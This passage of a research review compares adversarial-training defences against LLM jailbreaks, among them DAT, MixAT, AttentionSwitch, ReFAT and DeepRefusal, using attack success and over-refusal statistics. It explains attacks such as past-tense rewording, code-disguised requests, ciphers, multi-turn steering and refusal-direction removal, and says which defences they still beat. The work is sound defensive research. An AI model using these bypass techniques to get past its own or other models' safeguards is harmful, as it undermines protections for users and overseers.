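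Suppose 20% of real prompts for each harmful answer are in the past tense, and the generator is accurate except that it never produces past-tense prompts. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and with $M = 1$ the two risks can differ by as much as 0.4. The theorem therefore allows a model to be safe on everything the generator produces and still fail on every past-tense request.

Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and doing so would require knowing the true distribution. The theorem also applies to unfiltered samples for all harmful answers, whereas the training set contains the most successful samples for 100 of them. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of using a generator more than it supports this training set.

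### DAT compared with other defences

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and attacked them with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The Best-of-N attack randomly changes a request's spelling, capitals and word order until a version works. Direct sampling sends the plain request 1,000 times. PAIR rewrites the request over 20 rounds, and Inpainting samples prompts from a diffusion model, as DAT does. An attack succeeds on a request if any of its attempts gets a harmful answer.

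The Llama results below include two baselines that work on the model's internal activations, latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breakers. "Any" is the share of requests on which at least one attack worked. The last column shows compliance on XSTest, so a lower figure means more over-refusal.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
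| Nothing extra | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbations only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

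DAT has by far the lowest worst-case rate. Its compliance is the same as when training with perturbations alone, so extra refusals don't explain the gain. Compliance was still almost 20 points lower than the original model's. Circuit breakers kept compliance high, but their training data included XSTest. The Llama model's general ability hardly changed.

On Qwen, at least one attack worked on 18% of requests after DAT, 75% after MixAT with GCG and 93% after training on perturbations alone. With DAT, XSTest compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, and scores on two sets of science questions fell by 3.5 and 4.6 points. DAT also used 40 search steps per perturbation on this model, twice as many as the perturbation-only baseline, so the new prompts may not account for all of the gain in robustness.

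#### Prompts and perturbations fix different failures

The rows for perturbations only and generated prompts only show what each part of the method does alone. Perturbations stop Best-of-N completely, but Inpainting still works on 88% of requests. Generated prompts cut Inpainting to 23% but leave Best-of-N at 88%. In both cases at least one attack works on 88% of requests, and only combining the two parts lowers that figure, as the split into two errors predicts.

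In practice the errors are harder to tell apart. Hu and colleagues restrict the number of search steps but set no effective limit on the size of a perturbation, so in principle the search could move from one prompt to the embeddings of a different prompt of the same length. The Inpainting results suggest that 20 steps don't take it far enough to substitute for new prompts.

#### How many prompts, and which ones

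Using more generated prompts per request also helped. On Llama, going from one to 16 cut the Inpainting ASR from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence for their theorem, but more samples represent the generator's own distribution better without showing that this distribution is any closer to that of real prompts.

The choice of samples mattered at least as much as their number. At equal compliance, training on the 16 best prompts per request left ASR at 22%, compared with 61% for the 16 worst, and even a single good prompt did better than 16 bad ones.

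That is a much larger effect than Gupta and colleagues found for hard jailbreaks, but the comparison is more extreme. The worst samples fail even against the undefended model, and some may barely be harmful requests. A fairer baseline would be 16 random samples, preferably drawn from those that worked at least once. The result shows that a developer should discard the generated prompts that fail, but it gives little evidence about how to rank the ones that work.

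#### The gain is mostly on the same kind of attack

The Inpainting test uses the same technique that generated DAT's training data but applies it to new requests, so it tests DAT on held-out prompts. GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N are attack families DAT did not train on. On Llama, DAT did better than training on perturbations alone against PAIR, worse against GCG and the same against Best-of-N.

Without Inpainting, the share of Llama requests broken by at least one attack would be 13% to 17% for perturbations alone and 8% to 18% for DAT. Those ranges overlap, so nearly all of the 52-point improvement on this model depends on Inpainting. On Qwen, the ranges are 14% to 34% for perturbations alone and 5% to 8% for DAT. DAT is clearly better there, although the extra search steps and lower compliance may have contributed.

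Inpainting is still a useful test of a defence. It broke every earlier defence in the comparison, and its prompts transferred to other models far more often than those of GCG or Best-of-N. Its prompts were also more varied by embedding distance, but GCG and Best-of-N are easy to beat on this measure because they only modify a given request.

### MixAT adds rewrites before the perturbation

MixAT, the method in *MIXAT*, takes an earlier and simpler approach to the same problem. A language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority. The training procedure then searches for an embedding shift around the rewrite, or around the plain request about half the time. For a request $x$ with rewrites $R(x)$, the rewritten half of the training covers

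$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The rewrites give the search more places to start, and the perturbations cover the space around each one.

The paper tests seven kinds of attack on 40 requests and reports the worst-case rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one attack works. This rate can be much higher than the success rate of any single attack. If three attacks each break a different two requests out of ten, each has a success rate of 20%, but together they break 60%. Each cell below gives the worst-case rate, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answers.

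| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 100% / 98.8% | 90.0% / 98.0% | 100% / 98.8% |
| Perturbations only | 67.5% / 50.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 82.5% / 42.0% |
| Rewrites only | 77.5% / 94.0% | 70.0% / 84.4% | 100% / 92.0% |
| Both, used separately | 22.5% / 47.2% | 37.5% / 32.8% | |
| MixAT | 15.0% / 74.0% | 25.0% / 40.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% / 56.4% | 15.0% / 47.6% | |

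Neither perturbations nor training on rewrites does much for the worst case alone. On Llama, perturbations cut the GCG success rate to 7.5% but left PAIR at 70%. Training on rewrites cut the success rate of persuasion attacks to 2.5% but left GCG at 52.5%. Using both brings most of the gain. Applying the perturbations to the rewrites adds a little more, protecting five more requests out of 40 on Llama and three more on Zephyr.

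MixAT causes severe over-refusal. The Llama model answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests before MixAT training and 40% after, although the paper describes MixAT as the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness. A developer can reduce over-refusal after training by scaling down the added LoRA weights, and the paper finds that scaling them to between half and full strength keeps most of the robustness. Hu and colleagues report 66% XSTest compliance for the Llama model before adversarial training, compared with 98% here, so the figures are comparable only within each paper.

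MixAT trained only on persuasion rewrites, so most of the other attacks count as unseen. PAIR and TAP also reword requests in ordinary language, so they are closer to unseen variants of the training attack, and each succeeded on only 2.5% of requests on Llama. GCG is the clearest unseen family, and it worked on 22.5% of requests. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training mix cut this to 2.5% but raised the training cost from about $8 to $64.

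Updating the attacks during training also helped. Computing them all against the original model before training raised the worst-case rate on Llama from 25% to 52.5%. Outdated perturbations probably caused most of the increase, because the rewrites follow fixed strategies that don't depend on the target model.

#### Adding one attack to the test

Hu and colleagues tested the published Llama model that MixAT had trained with GCG. Their versions of GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and direct sampling each worked on no more than 4% of requests. Inpainting worked on 77%, which was also the worst-case rate, compared with 15% in MixAT's own tests. The two sets of tests also used different requests and numbers of attempts, but the new attack, inpainting, accounts for nearly all of the increase.

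A worst-case attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone thought to run, but it is still more informative than an average. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and found an average success rate of 9% on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Half the attacks never worked on that model, but one worked 82% of the time.

Frontier models are also more vulnerable to some attacks than others, though the attacks succeed much less often. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP succeeded in 5.0% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1, while one-shot persuasion succeeded in 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Testing with TAP alone would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

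### The limit a pool sets on selection

A selection rule can only choose prompts that are in the pool, so if the pool has no past-tense requests, the training set won't either. Adding prompts to the pool can't raise the lowest ASR achievable with a fixed budget, and may reduce it, because every old subset is still available. Selection still matters within a given pool, since some subsets generalise better than others to types of prompt they lack. But if no subset generalises to the past tense, a better rule won't help, and the developer needs to add different prompts.

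A few prompts are sometimes enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on rewrites of 50 other requests. They measured over-refusal as the refusal rate on harmless requests about the same topics.

| Past-tense share of training data | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
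| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 394 rewrites were the same in every run, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed. So the share of ordinary conversations controlled over-refusal, and including any past-tense examples closed most of the gap. The test used held-out prompts from the same rewriting model, so it doesn't show whether the fix extends to other simple rewordings.

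Most selection rules would probably select past-tense prompts once they are in the pool, because a prompt type that works 57% of the time on the first attempt ranks high under both hardest-first selection and uncertainty sampling. The hard part is coming up with the prompt type, which DAT uses a generator to do.

### Gaps in the generator

A generator is in effect a very large pool, and it also misses some types of prompts. DAT starts sampling from the opening of a harmful answer. If that opening is in English, the most likely prompts are presumably in English too, so translated requests would be rare. An answer that begins by agreeing to give instructions also fits a present-tense request better than a question about history. DAT may therefore seldom produce translated requests or questions about history, the two types that motivated it. Its training texts were also at most 128 tokens long,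 too short for long role-play scenarios or gradual steering over many turns.

*CHASE* is a more direct test because it includes translation. Its attack generator started without jailbreak templates, and the researchers expected reinforcement learning to lead it to framings such as fiction, personas and academic context. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the generated prompts and tested it on five attacks absent from training: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, persuasion and translation into four low-resource languages. The average harm score fell by 43.2%. *CHASE* also reports that an otherwise identical model trained on a fixed attack family did not generalise to these attacks, which suggests that the broader set of prompts helped.

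Translation was the exception, with its harm score on JailbreakBench rising from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. *CHASE* attributes this to slightly weaker safety across languages after fine-tuning, and stresses that the score is still low. Even so, the increase shows that training on a generator's output can leave a model no better, or slightly worse, at resisting a type of attack missing from that output. Handwritten role-play templates still worked 27.8% of the time, although personas were among the framings that the generator was supposed to discover.

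Combining sources that miss different kinds of prompts may work better than using one generator, as adding GCG suffixes did for MixAT. A developer could also give the diffusion model harmful answers in several languages, or answers written as historical accounts, and check whether it generates the missing prompts. Hu and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could run the 20-attempt past-tense attack on them to test whether DAT fixes the problem that motivated it.

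## Defences for which the choice of attack family matters little

Hu and colleagues look for prompts that the training pool lacks, but a rival view is that developers may not need them. If jailbreaks differ in wording but all switch off refusal through the same mechanism inside the model, training can target that mechanism directly, and the choice of harmful prompts matters much less. If this shared-mechanism hypothesis is correct, a model trained only on plain harmful requests should resist role-play, optimised suffixes and encoded text about as well as a model trained on those attacks.

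### How AttentionSwitch works

The defence in *AttentionSwitch* leaves all of a model's weights unchanged. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains many attention heads, components that collect information from earlier tokens and pass it on. AttentionSwitch picks a fifth of the heads and turns the output of each one up or down by a factor

$$\alpha = \exp\!\left[\lambda \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

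Here $\tilde q$ is the head's normalised query, a vector of length $d$ that it uses to look for relevant earlier tokens. The method learns $w$ and $b$ separately for each head. The constant $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$ and the tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the factor lies between 0.2 and 5. A tanh of 0.5 multiplies the head's output by about 2.2, and one of −0.5 multiplies it by about 0.45. Since the query depends on the text, the method can amplify a head for one prompt and weaken the same head for another.

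The method jointly learns which heads to scale and how to scale them. It first trains the scaling factors with every head active. It then gives each head a score, adds random noise to the scores so that it tries different subsets, and scales only the top 20% while updating both scores and factors. Finally, it locks in the 20% with the best scores and trains their factors a little longer. The result has on the order of 10,000 learned numbers, for models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

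Using a fixed factor for each head lowered average rejection of attacks from 96.6% to 82.9%, and choosing the heads before the factors lowered it to 92.7%. Runs with different random seeds shared 71–79% of their selected heads, compared with 20% by chance, so a fairly stable set of heads seems to matter for refusal. The paper compares selected heads only across seeds, and comparing them after training on different attack families would test the shared-mechanism hypothesis more directly.

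### Training on one family at a time

The researchers trained five chat models on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Depending on the run, the harmful prompts were all plain requests, all human-written jailbreaks, all GCG suffixes, or five of each. The researchers then tested every model on 235 prompts from each of nine kinds of attack. The table averages the results over the five models. Its first four columns show the share of attacks rejected, and over-refusal was measured on XSTest.

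| Harmful training prompts | All nine attacks | Human-written jailbreaks | Five other optimised attacks | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 57.2% | 75.0% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| Human-written only | 98.32% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 97.18% | 93.7% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| Five of each | 96.58% | 88.7% | 98.2% | 92.3% | 10.1% |

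The averages differ by less than two points, which supports the view that the choice of attack family matters little. The relative difference is larger: about half as many attacks got past the models trained on human-written jailbreaks as past those trained on plain requests.

Six of the nine attacks nominally fall outside all three training families. Five of them search for strings of tokens that make the model comply, as GCG does, so they are closer to variants of GCG than to new families. The sixth, PAIR, rewrites the request in ordinary language. The model trained on plain requests is therefore the best test of generalisation, because its training included no jailbreaks. It still rejected about 94% of the human-written jailbreaks and of PAIR's.

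Oddly, the models trained on five prompts of each kind rejected fewer human-written jailbreaks than the models trained on none. The gap comes mostly from two models, DeepSeek and OpenChat, which rejected only 73% and 74%. Repeat runs of the mixed version with other seeds gave nearly the same overall averages, so training randomness is an unlikely cause. The choice of prompts may have mattered. With 20 prompts of each kind, rejection of human-written jailbreaks rose to 98.3%. The number of examples made more difference here than the attack family, as it did in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*.

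Over-refusal rose only slightly on XSTest, but XSTest contains no harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, so it can't detect whether a model has learned to refuse that style. Learning to do so would help most against human-written attacks and PAIR, the two columns where training on human-written attacks gives the best results. Training on plain requests doesn't teach a model to refuse the style, and in the WildTeaming experiments it caused almost no over-refusal of jailbreak-styled prompts. If it protects a model nearly as well, a developer might prefer it for that reason.

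The experiment has no matching runs with ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the attack family matters little because the method acts on attention heads. These models had all learned some refusal beforehand, and perhaps any method would extend it from a few plain examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set rejected 96.1% of attacks, and AttentionSwitch's advantage in that comparison is that it keeps the model helpful. Models trained with AttentionSwitch gave helpful answers to 97.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 24.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

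### Removing the refusal feature during training

More direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They build on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. At each layer, the refusal feature is the difference between two averages:

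$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the model answers. Each average covers 500 instructions. Removing the feature means subtracting the part of the activation that points along it,

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h)$$

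where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If an activation is $(3, 4)$ and $\hat r$ is $(1, 0)$, removal leaves $(0, 4)$. The model keeps the rest of what it represents about the prompt but loses its main sign that the request is harmful.

Jailbreaks seem to do something similar. The researchers attacked three models with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates, then compared the activations for each successful attack with those for the original request. All four attacks shifted the activations away from the harmful side of the refusal feature, by far more than chance would explain. When they reset the feature to its average value for undisguised harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

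The reset is strong evidence, but another explanation is possible. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless prompts, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this property to identify the direction in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Resetting the feature might therefore block an attack that had worked in some other way. Scores for ordinary conversation barely changed after the reset, so the models weren't refusing everything, but the test did not include harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

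Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains the model to refuse harmful requests while removing its refusal feature on half of the harmful examples. It recomputes the feature every four steps because training changes the activations. The model has to find other signs of harm, much as it would under attack, and nobody has to write or search for a jailbreak. ReFAT adds about half a forward pass per example, while R2D2, which trains against freshly optimised suffixes, needs more than 2,500 passes.

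The table shows attack success rates averaged over Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The 5,000 harmful requests used for training were apparently undisguised, so no model in the table was trained on the attacks.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 50.7% | 46.0% | 30.8% | 35.4% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.1% | 10.8% | 8.9% |
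| Embedding perturbations | 15.5% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| ReFAT | 13.8% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 7.3% | 8.4% |

Ordinary refusal training and ReFAT used the same requests and refusals, so the difference in their results comes from removing the refusal feature. Compared with ordinary refusal training, ReFAT cut GCG's success rate by 33 points and PAIR's by 20, with no rise in over-refusal. In Gupta and colleagues' work, choosing hard jailbreaks gained about three points, and most of that gain disappeared at equal over-refusal. This suggests working on the training method before the prompts, though the researchers did not test whether better prompts would improve ReFAT further.

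They also argue that removing the feature approximates the worst possible change to the activations. That claim rests on ranking the refusal feature against 99 random directions, but an attacker who searches for a harmful direction could find a worse one than any of those.

A developer who uses ReFAT may not need many kinds of jailbreak, but still has to choose the harmful and harmless prompts that define the refusal direction. Several GCG suffixes still got through by pushing the Llama model to answer in Italian or in an informal English dialect. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from standard English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

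### Earlier methods that trained on plain requests

Two methods from 2024 also avoided jailbreak prompts, and both left gaps.

Embedding-space training, which MixAT and DAT later built on, trains a model to refuse despite small shifts in a prompt's embeddings. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, this took about 299 times less compute than R2D2 and carried over well to optimised suffixes. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, PAIR's stayed at 40%. Training with a different loss cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5% on Mistral-7B and zero on Phi-3-mini, so the result depends heavily on the training objective. Hu and colleagues later attacked a model trained with embedding perturbations, using prompts from a diffusion model, and succeeded on 88% of requests.

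The wording of the training requests mattered too. Most were commands, and the trained models tended to refuse a request phrased as a command but answer it when it was phrased as a polite question, whether or not the request was harmful. After the original version of the training, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of 40 harmless commands, down from 97.5%.

Safe unlearning targets the model's harmful answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, reason that jailbreaks vary widely but the harmful answers they produce are much alike. Using 100 plain harmful requests, they trained the model to be less likely to give a harmful answer and more likely to refuse, and they mixed ordinary conversations into the training. They then attacked the model with 100 other requests.

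| Llama-3.1-8B trained with | Human-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 67.8% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusals only | 54.3% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Safe unlearning | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 29.6% |

Like ReFAT, the method made a very large difference on the same harmful requests. Here it also made the Llama model refuse nearly 30% of harmless prompts that look risky, but over-refusal on Mistral rose only to 7.2%. PAIR attacks on Mistral still succeeded for 26% of requests.

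Zhang and colleagues found that many of PAIR's successful attacks were open-ended requests, such as asking for persuasive articles in support of a hateful position. Instructions for making a particular weapon share many steps, so unlearning some of these instructions generalises to others, but propaganda can take almost any form. Similarity between answers therefore explains generalisation better for some harmful topics than for others.

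### A test on requests disguised as code

Xie and colleagues use a harder test, an attack that hides a harmful request inside a programming task. Their own defence, DeepRefusal, extends the idea behind ReFAT. It finds one refusal direction before training and removes it at randomly chosen layers and token positions. It also starts some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and trains the model to refuse from there.

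The code attack is from an unseen family, and its success rates vary widely between models.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1% | 49.0% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58.8% | 0.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 45.7% | 42.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 0.0% | 73.5% | 0.0% |

On Llama-3 and Gemma, DeepRefusal almost eliminates an attack that ordinary refusal training does little to stop. A further experiment on Llama-3 kept the prompts fixed and varied only how often training removed the refusal direction. Without removal, the code attack succeeded 46.7% of the time and over-refusal was 20.0%. With a removal probability of 0.3, those rates were 0.8% and 23.5%. Always removing the direction barely changed the code attack's success rate (0.4%), but it cut GCG's from 22.0% to zero and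 raised over-refusal to 49.5%.

Mistral is the exception. The same training cut the success rate of GCG to 8% and of human-written templates to 1.5%, but code attacks still worked 73.5% of the time. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers, did far better on Mistral and far worse on both Llama models. The gap between code attacks and the others on Mistral would be hard to explain if every jailbreak relied on the refusal direction. More likely, several attack families share a mechanism, and which families share it depends on the model.

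### Attacks adapted to the defence

The optimised suffixes and rewritten prompts in the main AttentionSwitch results were apparently made against the undefended models. The researchers also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. For models trained only on plain requests, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Attack | Undefended model | Defended model, fixed attacks | Defended model, adapted attacks |
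|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

Both attacks succeed between two and three times as often when adapted. Average rejection falls to 85.2%, still better than the 79.5% and 65.7% of two rival defences that intervene inside the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence lowered the success rate of adapted PAIR only from 28.5% to 21.7%, although the defended model rejects over 98% of the fixed attacks. The single-family experiment used only fixed attacks, so the choice of family could matter more against an attacker who adapts.

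Someone who holds a model's weights can attack it by removing the refusal direction while the model runs. Xie and colleagues found that latent adversarial training, which perturbs internal activations during training, barely reduced this attack's success rate on Llama-3, from 92.5% to 91.0%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 1.2%, but the attack worked 48.0% of the time when it used a direction taken from the original model. With DeepRefusal, both rates were under 1% on Llama-3, although removing the direction still worked 36.9% of the time on Llama-2.

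The two teams disagree about recomputing the direction during training. ReFAT recomputes it, and the removal attack then succeeded on 10.4% of requests to Llama-3. When Xie and colleagues tried a version of DeepRefusal that also recomputes it, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. They say the recomputed directions were unstable. The experiments differ in other ways, so neither settles whether recomputing helps, but the benefit seems to depend on details of how training removes the feature.

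### Encoded text and multi-turn steering

Results on translated requests fit the shared-mechanism account fairly well. Xie and colleagues tested 440 harmful requests in each of five languages, without adding translated prompts to the training data. On Llama-3, DeepRefusal cut ASR from 20–29% to under 1% in every language. On Mistral, the highest rate fell from 57.3% to 5.9%. However, the test used translations of plain requests, and the suffixes that beat ReFAT by changing the language of the answer may be harder to stop.

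Ciphers may not work by suppressing the refusal feature. An attack can suppress the feature only if the model would otherwise have recognised the request as harmful. With encoded text, the model may not work out the meaning until it starts to answer, so the feature may not be active in the first place. This would be what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. Training a model to refuse without the feature helps if the prompt contains other signs of harm, but a cipher could hide those as well.

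The timing of a defence should matter here. AttentionSwitch scales heads only while the model processes the prompt, so it is unlikely to respond to meaning that first appears in the answer. DeepRefusal also trains at later positions, which might help a model stop once it has decoded the request.

Gradual steering raises a similar difficulty because ReFAT computes its feature from single instructions at the end of one user message. A conversation could lead to a harmful answer through messages that may each look harmless and would not trigger the feature on their own. The experiments on AttentionSwitch, ReFAT and DeepRefusal include no separate test of ciphers or of gradual multi-turn steering.

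A researcher could test whether the shared-mechanism account applies to ciphers by tracking the refusal feature token by token while a model reads and answers an encoded harmful request, then comparing the results with those for the same request in plain text and for an encoded harmless request. If the feature rises once the model decodes the text and the attack then pushes it down, the account applies to ciphers too. If the feature never rises, the model has failed to recognise the harm, and encoded examples may well be worth adding to the training set.
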